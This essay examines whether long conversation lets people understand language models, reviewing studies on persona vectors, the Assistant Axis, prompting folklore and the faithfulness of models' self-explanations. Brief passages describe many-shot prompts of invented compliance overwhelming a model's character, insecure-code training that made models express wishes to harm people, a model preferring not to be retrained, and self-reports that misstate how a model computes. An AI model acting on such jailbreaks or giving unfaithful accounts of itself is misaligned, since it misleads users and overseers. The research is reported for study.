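People who write instructions for a model are also making a prediction, because they expect the instructions to have some effect. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support. Each person wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and then predicted how the chatbot would score on eight scales. One scale ran from sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) to honest.

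The researchers compared these predictions with readings from inside the model, Llama 3.2 3B. To construct a reading for empathy, they had the model respond to a set of situations under instructions to be empathetic and again under instructions to be detached. They averaged the activations for each set of responses and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, **b**, is a direction in the space of possible activations. They then took the activations **a** at the last token of a participant's prompt and measured how far they pointed in that direction:

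score = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖

The dot product **a** · **b** is larger when the two lists of numbers agree more, and ‖**b**‖ is the length of **b**. After further scaling, a score of 1 was the strongest reading from prompts written to maximise the trait.

Participants had some idea of what their prompts would do. Their predictions correlated with the readings for all 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. (The researchers counted the two ends of each scale as separate traits and could not analyse "toxic", because its reading never registered.) But for 11 of the 15, the predictions were too high or too low on average. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest than the readings indicated, and less sycophantic. Their largest error was to greatly underestimate seriousness.

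This looks like optimism, but the comparison relies on readings of activations, and nobody measured whether the finished chatbots actually flattered people or told the truth. When the researchers checked the readings against prompts written to express each trait at five levels, the readings worked well for empathy and only moderately for sycophancy. For hallucination, the tendency to make things up, they explained about a third of the variation. Karny and colleagues also acknowledge that their coarse rating scale may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were. The correlations are therefore more trustworthy than the estimated size of the bias.

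About half the participants saw their readings in a chart before they talked with the chatbot. They rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, but they revised their prompts no more often than the others, ended up with similar chatbots, and did not feel better able to predict unintended behaviour. After using the chatbot, they reported more trust in it, 5.60 against 5.13 out of 7, although their trust had not grown significantly more during the experiment than the other group's. The researchers did not ask for a second round of trait predictions, so people may have learned something from the chart that the questionnaire did not measure.

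One participant did learn something from the chart. This person had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, saw that the model had not prioritized these qualities, and then received false information in the chat.

### Prompting lore

Users advise one another to say please, offer the model a tip, threaten it, or tell it that it is a world-class expert. Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested this advice in their *Prompting Science Reports* (2025). They asked several models difficult multiple-choice questions many times, changing only the wording around each question.

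Politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others, and these effects largely cancelled out over the whole set. Threats and tips generally made no significant difference to accuracy, although Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, had said that models tend to do better when people threaten them. Telling a model that it was an expert in the relevant field did not reliably make its answers more accurate, while telling it that it was a toddler often made them worse.

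These tests cover one kind of task, and an expert persona may still improve the tone or format of a report. The effects on single questions also suggest why people still believe in these prompting techniques. A user who says please and gets a better answer may have found a real effect on that question. But he is wrong to conclude that politeness helps in general, because he can't learn that from a conversation about one question.

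### How conversation produces false rules

Random sampling makes the problem worse. Suppose a model gives a usable answer 60% of the time, whatever a user adds to the request. The user gets a poor answer, adds "this is very important for my career", and tries again. The new answer has a 60% chance of being usable, even though the added phrase did nothing. Since people mostly change their wording after a failure, a useless phrase will usually seem to have worked.

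A more careful user might try each wording three times and compare. If both wordings succeed 60% of the time, the new one will come out ahead in about one comparison in three by luck. He would need about 350 trials of each to detect an improvement from 60% to 70% by the usual statistical standards. Researchers run that many trials, but hardly anyone does in a chat window.

A chat window normally shows one answer, so users don't see how much other answers to the same prompt would have differed. For *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) asked GPT-4 the same logic puzzle ten times. Keira is the eldest child in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister. The puzzle asks which of the three has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa. Two of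 the ten responses gave that answer throughout. Two more began with Keira but then gave an argument for Clarissa, one began with Keira and concluded that nobody had an elder brother, and the other five gave Keira. A user who saw only one of the two consistently correct responses could reasonably conclude that GPT-4 was reliable at such puzzles.

Seeing all ten answers does not guarantee that a user will draw the right lesson. In the experiment, 19 participants each considered one of four questions and saw both a single answer and sets of ten. Their ratings of trust and of how human the model seemed did not differ significantly between the two formats. Some participants sensibly used agreement among the answers to check accuracy. But one, who had asked who invented the light bulb, took the differing answers as a sign that the model was very knowledgeable.

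People's memory and motivation also limit the evidence they learn from. Ammari and colleagues cite research in which people accepted a chatbot's wrong answers because earlier ones had been good. They also analysed 10,536 messages, spanning more than a year, from ChatGPT conversations donated by 36 students. Revising prompts and expressing frustration predicted that a student would stop using ChatGPT. Apologies from ChatGPT predicted increased use the following week better than any successfully completed task did. If this holds more widely, people with hundreds of hours of experience are partly a self-selected group whose requests suited the model or who did not mind its mistakes. Their confidence may be justified for their own requests, but it is a poor guide to how the model handles other people's.

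Correct rules also go out of date. The freelancer who associated slang with human authors had no reason to doubt it until o1-pro came out. Companies update their models often, sometimes without changing the product name, and a user who no longer tests a rule will not notice when it stops working.

A person can avoid most of these errors by writing down a prediction, running both wordings many times and counting the results. But that is a small experiment, and she would learn something from it that she had not learned from months of conversation.

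### Teaching people how the system works

If use alone teaches so unreliably, explaining the system might help. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Use to Oversight* with 48 people who had little experience of AI writing tools. Half watched a video that covered only how to use a writing assistant. The other half watched a video that also explained how the assistant worked, including how a language model generated the suggestions, how the program filtered them, and how the user's text and instructions affected them.

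Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. The researchers had altered the assistant so that two of every five suggestions contained a spelling or grammar error. They expected the people who knew how it worked to steer it more deliberately and catch more errors.

People who watched the longer video learned more about the system but used it in mostly the same way. The two groups asked for similar numbers of suggestions, accepted and edited them at similar rates, and gave similar numbers of instructions. Independent ratings of relevance, flow and tone did not differ significantly. The main difference was that people who had learned how the system worked wrote letters with more errors, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. An exploratory analysis found that they had also accepted more of the faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. They rated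 the assistant as easier to use, but this difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Rismani and colleagues cautiously suggest that the explanation may have made people trust the assistant too much, which would fit the finding that people feel they understand something better after hearing that scientists understand it. Another possible cause is a difference in native language between the groups. Two thirds of the people who saw the shorter video were native English speakers, against 42% of those who saw the longer one. The researchers found no sign that this difference explained which suggestions people accepted, but they do not report checking whether it explained errors in the finished letters.

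The experiment's longer video mostly described the program around the language model, such as which text it sent and how it filtered the results. This doesn't help anyone spot a misspelled word, which takes knowledge of spelling, so the experiment does not show that understanding a system is useless. What people need to know depends on their task, and a short explanation can make them more comfortable without giving them any new control.

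### Familiarity and the five tests

Long use of a language model is most helpful for predicting its behaviour in familiar cases. Russell's frequent users are good evidence of this. Someone who has asked a model for hundreds of summaries almost certainly knows roughly what the next one will look like, but may still be wrong about how often the model fails if they have never counted.

Unfamiliar cases are harder to judge. Most of the frequent users coped with models they had never used, so some of what they knew applied to language models generally. But one failed almost completely on a new model without realizing it. Familiarity may therefore extend to a new case, but users get little warning when it doesn't.

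The evidence is weakest for users' ability to say what a model's behaviour depends on. Users can often name something that makes a difference, such as giving an example of the format they want. But prompting lore also includes many factors that make no general difference, and users rarely run the comparisons that would show which ones matter. People can also predict a model's behaviour well while being wrong about what it depends on, as some did in Popowski and colleagues' experiment.

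Someone who only chats with a language model can change its behaviour through the request, the system prompt and, in some products, the temperature. These are controls, like a car's pedals, and using them skilfully does not change the model itself. Users of open models can retrain them, but they do not learn how by chatting.

The word "testament", which experienced readers recognise as typical of AI, can be used to test whether they can tell a true explanation from a plausible false one. The model may have picked up the word from its pretraining text, or later training may have rewarded responses with that sort of uplifting tone. Both explanations fit every article that Russell's frequent users read, so reading another thousand would not help them choose. Comparing the model before and after its later training would help, but an ordinary chat product offers only the finished version.

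Premise 2 is therefore true if it means that fluent users can often predict and steer a model in situations they know well. Premise 1 needs them to do this in unfamiliar situations too, and when the parts of the model that produce a behaviour are changed. The evidence does not support that stronger claim.

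## Whether a model can be understood as a person is understood

It may seem too strict to say that people understand a model only if they can alter its parts, since we never ask this of people who understand each other. Suppose a woman has known a friend for twenty years. She knows that he goes quiet when he is offended, and she can explain why he left a job that everyone else thought he liked. She has never seen a scan of his brain and would learn little about him from one. Someone who has talked with a language model for hundreds of hours might claim to understand it in the same way:

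1. We understand friends through their reasons and habits, without neuroscience.
2. Long conversation gives the same grasp of a language model.
3. So long conversation gives understanding of the model.

This argument has an advantage over the one from prediction and control because it starts from the way we understand other people, which everyone accepts as understanding and nobody learns by examining a person's internal parts.

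### Beliefs without a theory of the brain

*What are large language models doing?*, by the philosopher Keith Frankish (2024), sets out a view on which a model has reasons we can understand, contrary to the obvious worry that it has none. Frankish contrasts two groups of theories about belief. Deep theories treat a belief as a state inside the brain that represents something and helps to cause behaviour. Shallow theories, including the one behind Dennett's intentional stance, treat it as a disposition of the whole system to respond in suitable ways across many situations. If shallow theories are right, we can work out what a model believes without assuming anything about its structure, just as we work out what a friend believes without assuming anything about the structure of his brain.

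Frankish tried this on ChatGPT 3.5. It told him that the novelist Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked it whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where Sally, whose favourite author is Balzac, should go to see the town where her favourite author married. The replies were all consistent with the first answer. Frankish thinks that we could have predicted them only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. Nobody could have predicted them by tracing billions of weights. If we knew only that engineers built the system to hold conversations, we could predict that it would give some appropriate reply, but we could predict that much about a model trained in a language we didn't know.

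Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it lets us reliably predict a large amount of its behaviour. On this view, a fluent user who says "it thinks I'm a beginner" may be stating a fact about the model. Frankish admits that this method of prediction sometimes fails. In one of his trials ChatGPT placed the wedding in Paris, and models sometimes produce incoherent replies that no set of beliefs would explain. But our friends are inconsistent too, and we still take them to have beliefs.

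### What the friend does not know

Now suppose that the woman's friend becomes irritable over a few months. She thinks he is reacting to his new manager, which would be just like him, but the cause could also be an overactive thyroid gland. Both explanations fit everything she has seen. Twenty years of friendship won't help her choose between them, but a blood test might. She still understands him, in that she knows his reasons and habits, but she doesn't understand the organs that make them possible.

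We understand friends without knowing how their brains work, so the argument can show at most that long conversation lets us understand a model in the same sense. Frankish's defence has the same limit. Shallow theories can cover people, animals and chess computers because they make no claim about what is inside them, so they cannot explain how a model works inside. He stresses that the beliefs we attribute need not be written down anywhere in the system.

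A defender could accept this but argue that we get to know a person by asking his friends, not his neurologist, and that a model's regular users may likewise know what is worth knowing about it. This argument assumes that there is someone, or something like someone, for the users to know.

### The character and the network

A human brain normally comes with one person, who is the one talking when it produces speech. The relation between a network and the character a user talks to is looser. Ben Schmidt wrote *You've never talked to a language model* (2023) in response to the excitement over Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had declared its love for a journalist. He points out that the network predicts both sides of a conversation, although the software lets it write only one. Two people who had to swap sides in the middle of a chess game would be disoriented, but two chess engines would play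 on as before. A language model can likewise continue either speaker. Schmidt concludes that the model is the author of a character. We can talk about what Mr Darcy wanted, as long as we remember that Jane Austen wrote him, but a reader can know Darcy very well without knowing how Austen worked.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed a similar account in 2023, in which a chat assistant is role-playing. We can then use words such as "believes" and "wants" about the role without attributing human characteristics to the network. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who all work at Anthropic, develop the idea in detail in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), citing Shanahan among several people who had it before them. In their account, a network learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, because it cannot predict text well otherwise. For example, to plausibly continue a story in which Linda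 asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, the network needs some model of what each of them knows and wants. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as it is to David and Linda.

A chat window hides this difference because the program behind it always formats the user's words as one side of a dialogue. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without that formatting, the model continued the text as if the request were a line in a programmer's notebook file, filling in the technical details that would come next instead of writing a poem.

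Jan Kulveit developed a related account largely by talking to models, especially Claude. In *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology*, he describes a surface layer of near-reflexes, such as stock refusals and remarks that the user has made an interesting point. Beneath it is a character layer with stable traits and intentions. He compares it to Gandalf, who is very unlikely to start arguing near the end of *The Lord of the Rings* that magic is superstition. The deepest layer, which he calls the predictive ground, models everything in the text, including the user, and does not have values in the way characters do. On his account, a formulaic reply to someone in despair may give way to a more thoughtful one as the conversation goes on because the character has overridden the reflex. A novel-length prompt full of invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can overwhelm the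 character because the predictive ground follows the pattern.

Kulveit's account of Claude is impressive for one based on familiarity with its behaviour, and a study of another model's internals fits part of it. Kulveit says that when Claude plays Socrates, the result is still recognisably Claude. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examines Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many simpler features. It compares the model answering as itself, playing one of four assigned characters, and writing stories. The assigned characters kept a core of features associated with the Assistant, though to varying degrees. This doesn't confirm Kulveit's claim about Claude, but it suggests that a careful user can notice something real about a model.

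Kulveit admits that we have no tools to verify an account of this type, and warns that the more a user assumes these layers, the more likely the model is to display them. This problem is worse with language models than with people. A friend may go along with our theory of him for a while, but a language model continues whatever text it receives, and after a long conversation that text includes the user's theory. A user who believed in two layers, or five, could find that belief equally well confirmed.

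Marks and colleagues do not know how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant as an actor plays a part. People who hold this view often draw the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. If the first view is right, we could know the Assistant perfectly and still not know what the network might do in unusual circumstances. Both views predict much the same behaviour in ordinary conversation, so talking to the Assistant for longer is a poor way to choose between them.

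### Reading a mind that is not like ours

We understand people partly by imagining ourselves in their place. To guess how a friend will take bad news, we imagine receiving it and adjust for how he differs from us. Researchers dispute how much of our understanding of others comes from this and how much from general knowledge about people. Imagining ourselves in someone's place is reliable only if the other mind works roughly as ours does, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-path method of adding gives us little reason to expect this of a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research on whether models can reason about people's beliefs. Models match human performance on static tests, but there is limited evidence that they use similar representations and mechanisms to produce their answers.

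The best reply is that training rewarded the network for predicting what people write, so we may be able to predict the Assistant by imagining a person in its position, even if the network is nothing like a brain. Marks and colleagues collect examples in which the Assistant seems to behave as such a person would. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Both statements would be quite natural from a person in the same job, though they are strange for a program to output.

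Thinking about character may even help with unfamiliar cases. In experiments that Marks and colleagues discuss, researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple requests. The models then expressed a wish to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of person would secretly put security holes in someone's program. A malicious person might, so the training made the Assistant more like one. When the training requests openly asked for insecure code, the models did not become malicious. Similarly, a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act rather than to bully.

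The explanation is persuasive, but it came after the results. A person who writes insecure code could also be a careless beginner or a teacher preparing an exercise, and neither wants to hurt anyone. To call the explanation a prediction, we would need to know in advance which of these people the network would resemble.

Some of the mistakes models make do not look human. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letter R in "strawberry" while being good at much harder tasks. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered that this was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the limits of the network, which they treat as the author of a character. An author who thinks that water boils at 50°C will write a brilliant chemist who says so, but the mistake is the author's. This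 is plausible, but it makes the account difficult to refute, because human-like behaviour counts in its favour and most other behaviour can be attributed to poor execution. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to decide whether a behaviour supports their account. If these errors do come from the network, fluent users cannot predict them from their knowledge of the character. The same applies to the people in Vafa and colleagues' survey, who expected a model that could handle economics to be able to do arithmetic.

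A model may also differ from a friend in its motives. When a friend reassures us, we explain it by his wish to comfort us. Frankish, who is willing to attribute beliefs to models, thinks they have no such wishes. People want to inform and comfort each other because they are living, social creatures with needs, and a model has no needs that talking to us could meet. He grants it a single desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game by giving replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. On his view, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because that was a good move in the game, much as a chess computer moves its bishop. If he is right, a user who explains a model's reassurance by its kindness will often predict the reassurance correctly but be wrong about the reason for it.

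Marks and colleagues attribute more to the Assistant than Frankish would. They argue that if Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, we can predict that it will also prefer not to be retrained to answer them. In an experiment that bears on the disagreement, they wrote the beginning of a *user's* message, in which a coin toss would decide which of two tasks the model should do, and let the network supply the result. In one version, heads meant solving a problem about dice and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it usually favoured the task it had preferred in other tests, whereas the base model from which Anthropic trained it typically gave each result a probability of about half.

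This result is hard to explain as an attempt to write a realistic chat, since real coins do not favour pleasant tasks. But it also complicates a clear separation of character and network, because the Assistant's preferences affected words that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. An ordinary user would never see this effect, because users write their own messages in a chat window.

### Characters as directions in the network

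Kulveit and Schmidt wrote about characters on the evidence of conversation. Interpretability researchers have since found ways to measure them. The starting point is the persona vector, the kind of direction that Karny and colleagues used to read empathy and sycophancy from a model's activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues published the method in 2025, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a researcher needs only to describe a trait in ordinary language for an automatic procedure to extract its direction. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) gives a version for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. The model answers each question twice, once under instructions to be altruistic and once under opposite instructions. Another model rates both answers for altruism from 0 to 100, and the researchers keep the pair only if the first scores at least 50 and the second scores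 less. Then, at a given layer,

**v** = average over pairs of (activations for the altruistic answer − activations for the other answer)

To change the model's behaviour, researchers add a multiple of this vector while the network is running:

new activations = old activations + *α***v**

Adding a trait's vector with a positive coefficient *α* strengthens the trait, and a negative *α* suppresses it. According to Marks and colleagues, Chen's team found vectors for evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make things up, and adding them produced the corresponding behaviour. Instructions, examples in the prompt and further training could also move a model along these directions.

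Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended the method from single traits to whole characters. They had three open models, with between 27 and 70 billion weights, play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each model answered the same 240 questions under five different prompts for every role, and the researchers averaged the activations for each role to get a point. They then looked for the directions along which these points differed most. The main one was almost the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures towards one end and evaluators and consultants towards the other. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, the default Assistant lay only 0.03 from the end. Lu and colleagues define a similar direction, the Assistant Axis, directly:

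**axis** = average activations as the default Assistant − average activations across the other roles

Moving a model along this axis changed the identity it presented. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that it was a language model developed in China by an Alibaba laboratory. When they pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often made the models' responses theatrical and mystical.

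The axis also supports the reply that the character comes from human text. Lu and colleagues took two base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". Pushing the models towards the Assistant end made them describe supportive and professional work more often, including the work of therapists and consultants. Later training seems to have built the Assistant largely from the kinds of helpful people the models could already imitate.

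These results help the case for conversation by showing that the assistant character has a basis in the network's activations. A user who says that a model is sycophantic, or that it is no longer acting like itself, may be describing something that researchers can measure and that affects what the model writes next. But the researchers established this by reading and changing activations, and the character accounts for only part of what they read. On ordinary chat replies, the directions that distinguish characters explained between 19% and 34% of the variation in activations. Variation is only a rough guide to importance, but most of the rest probably concerns the content and grammar of the reply. Even complete knowledge of the character would not explain other things the network does, such as how it finds the capital of France.

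Lu and colleagues' findings about long conversations are more troubling for the fluent user. They had other models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The three models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Where the next reply fell depended mostly on the content of the latest message, which explained 53 to 77% of the variation. The models tended to move away from the Assistant when the user pressed them to reflect on their own workings or disclosed emotional distress.

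Over long conversations about feelings or the nature of the self, the models' character became less and less like the one they started with. People might hope to find out what a model is really like through such conversations, because they usually teach us more about a friend. The users were simulated and the largest commercial models may be more stable, so the size of the effect in everyday use is uncertain.

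Lu and colleagues could also hold a model in place. During a conversation, they checked how far the activations *h* pointed along the axis *v*, and corrected them if the result fell below a chosen minimum *τ*:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

If the activations are already at or above the minimum, the last term is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, the formula raises them to the minimum. Applying this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, cut harmful replies to prompts that assign a dangerous character by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. A user can try to bring the Assistant back by changing the subject, but Lu and colleagues directly changed some of the activations that produce its behaviour.

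A model can lose its assigned persona and still converse well. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes AI agents, programs that keep a model working over many sessions, whose developers had given them a persona in the system prompt. Because of a software quirk, agents kept their conversation history when a session resumed but lost the instructions describing the persona. Some then chatted appropriately while identifying themselves as the underlying software. After a recovery through conversation, only 1 of 18 agents that had lost their instructions was still speaking as the assigned persona, compared with all 17 that had kept them. Anyone who judged by how natural the conversation felt could easily have missed the change.

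### Why a model seems like someone

People felt that they were talking to someone long before language models existed. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for a keyword, swapped words such as "I" and "you", and put part of the sentence into a template. It could answer "I am tired of waiting" with "How long have you been tired of waiting?" If it found no keyword, it could reply with a stock remark such as "Please go on." *LLMorphism* (2026) recounts that users nevertheless attributed understanding, empathy and involvement to it.

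ELIZA shows that a conversation can feel easy and personal when the program is doing almost nothing. It doesn't show that the same is true of language models, and it doesn't refute Frankish's argument. If he had asked ELIZA about Balzac's wedding, attributing a belief about Berdychiv to it would not have helped him predict its replies. Attributing beliefs to ELIZA stops working after a few questions, while with ChatGPT it worked through a whole series of them. ELIZA discredits the feeling of knowing someone when a user offers that feeling as evidence in place of predictions that could have turned out wrong.

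That feeling may well grow with use. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked a representative sample of Americans about ChatGPT, and 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to it, according to *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it. This correlation doesn't show whether frequent users notice something that others miss, long use creates the impression of a mind, or people who already see a mind in ChatGPT enjoy talking to it more.

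People's impression of language models can change without any new experience of one. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues divided 470 American adults with no special knowledge of AI into four groups. Three groups each watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, and the fourth watched nothing. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess 40 mental capacities. The companion group's average rating was 2.76, against 2.40 for the others. Its ratings were higher for emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62) and for cognitive ones such as reasoning and remembering (5.00 against 4.47), but not for bodily ones such as feeling tired. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video.

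These differences are modest, and people who watched no video were already willing to say that models reason. Still, the models were the same whichever video people watched, so a description changed their ratings. Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their ratings (4.95 out of 7, compared with 4.47 for those who watched none). People who watched the machine video, which explained how a model generates text, did not attribute fewer mental capacities to models than people who watched nothing.

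Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and added factual questions, each accompanied by an answer from a language model. Some answers contradicted themselves, such as one that described scuba diving at the sunken city of Port Royal as possible and then as completely banned by the authorities. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to go along with answers like this. The experiment does not show why, but one possible reason is that when a friend contradicts himself, we look for something sensible he could have meant, and usually find it. A user who does the same for a model may explain away mistakes that would have helped her understand it.

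## Whether a model can tell you how it works

Chat models readily explain how they solved a problem, why they chose a word or what they would do in a difficult situation. Researchers call such statements self-reports. If self-reports were reliable, conversation alone could teach someone about a model's internal steps. But an explanation can be plausible (convincing to people) without being faithful (naming what actually produced the output).

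### How Claude 3.5 Haiku explains its arithmetic

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

The researchers also traced the features behind the answer, which is how they found the two parallel paths. A feature is a pattern of activations that responds to a particular concept. On one path, features for numbers of roughly the right size led to a feature for totals near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 led to a feature for totals that end in 5. Together, these last two features point to 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

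The model's explanation is partly right, because the model does seem to have memorised the sums of single digits. But the explanation leaves out the rough estimate and describes carrying instead. Anthropic suggests that this is because the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Pretraining text contains many explanations of addition by people who carry the 1, so a network that predicts such text learns to explain addition that way. It learns to add as training adjusts whichever weights make correct totals more likely, without requiring the method to match the explanation.

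The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also affects Claude's output when nobody has asked for a sum. For example, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and a model can work out this date by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the year Claude predicted in a citation changed from 1995 to 1998. A user would not expect this from Claude's explanation that it carries the 1.

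### Explanations that help an observer predict

Tracing a computation takes a researcher several hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words, so nobody can check many self-reports this way. A quicker test is counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output when the input changes. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can. An observer who believes this explanation will expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. If the model answers that penguins can't fly, the explanation has misled the observer about the model.

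To measure this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new questions related to each explanation. People judged which answer the explanation implied, and the researchers compared this with what the model actually answered:

precision = questions where the model gave the implied answer / questions where the explanation implied an answer

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 80% on questions with two possible answers. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not common there. But it answered no when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.

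Chen and colleagues also made a model explain answers that it had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can distinguish poor explanations from better ones. But an explanation's precision did not correlate with people's ratings of how logical and factually correct it was. Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore not make those explanations better guides to the model.

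A precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, since an observer might have predicted well without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had observers make each prediction twice, without the explanation and then with it. They calculated

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%, because the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors.

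The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. A model might have to decide from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. Five other language models, acting as observers, then predicted its answer for a real patient from the same data who differed in one or two respects, such as age. The explanations helped the observers predict the answers of all 18 models, with gains of 11% to 37%.

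But in about 6 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2 gave one such explanation for a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

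This example was not typical in suggesting a hidden preference about gender. In an income-prediction task, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race or age made no clear difference. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble putting their criteria into words and were not concealing a social bias.

### People as observers

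Explanations may help human observers less than they help other models. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people saw GPT-4's answer to one yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

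Some of the extra confidence may come from making the same kind of judgment a second time, and the study is too small to measure a slight improvement in accuracy precisely. Still, people became much more confident while remaining wrong more than a third of the time. The explanation helped when it stated a rule that applied to the second question, but in other cases it drew attention to something irrelevant. One person read GPT-4's comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly predicted that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

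Hong and Roth gave a similar task to two language models, and explanations raised their accuracy by about 15 and 30 percentage points on average. On the questions people had also answered, a model judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time. So the gains Mayne and colleagues found with model observers are not good estimates of how much a human user would learn.

### What a useful explanation need not contain

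Mayne and colleagues also compared each model's explanation with explanations by other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its later answers, even when the other model was more capable. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer could not get from its inputs and outputs.

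The result may have another cause. Suppose a model believes that chest pain matters more than cholesterol in diagnosing heart disease. This belief will affect both its explanation for one patient and its diagnosis of the next. The explanation will therefore help an observer predict the next diagnosis, even if the model only reported what it believes about heart disease and did not examine how it reached the first diagnosis. Another model may hold different medical beliefs and so give a less useful explanation. An observer could also learn the first model's belief by asking it enough medical questions.

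Counterfactual simulatability also cannot detect the error in Claude's account of how it adds, because carrying and the two-path method give the same totals whenever the model adds correctly, just as the two calculators do. The explanation helps readers predict the model's answers even though it misdescribes how the model computes them.

Faithfulness is also hard to test directly. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper skeptical that self-explanations come from genuine introspection, points out that a model can give different answers and explanations when a question is repeated. One inconsistent pair is therefore weak evidence for or against faithfulness. Asking for an explanation can also change the model's performance on the question, so the researcher may not be studying the answer the model would otherwise have given.

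### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text can influence the answer, because the network receives it as input when producing the answer.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compare explanations that a model writes after answering with reasoning that it writes beforehand. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini tried to predict each model's exact answer to another question about the same passage. Seeing the explanation raised the share of exact predictions by 3 to 4 percentage points, while seeing the reasoning raised it by 18 to 24 points.

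The researchers also tested an explanation from a separate program, which altered parts of the passage, measured how the model's output changed, and identified the most influential sentence. Telling GPT-5 mini which sentence this was raised its exact predictions by 10 to 17 points. This simple experiment on the input was therefore more informative than asking the model to justify its output afterwards.

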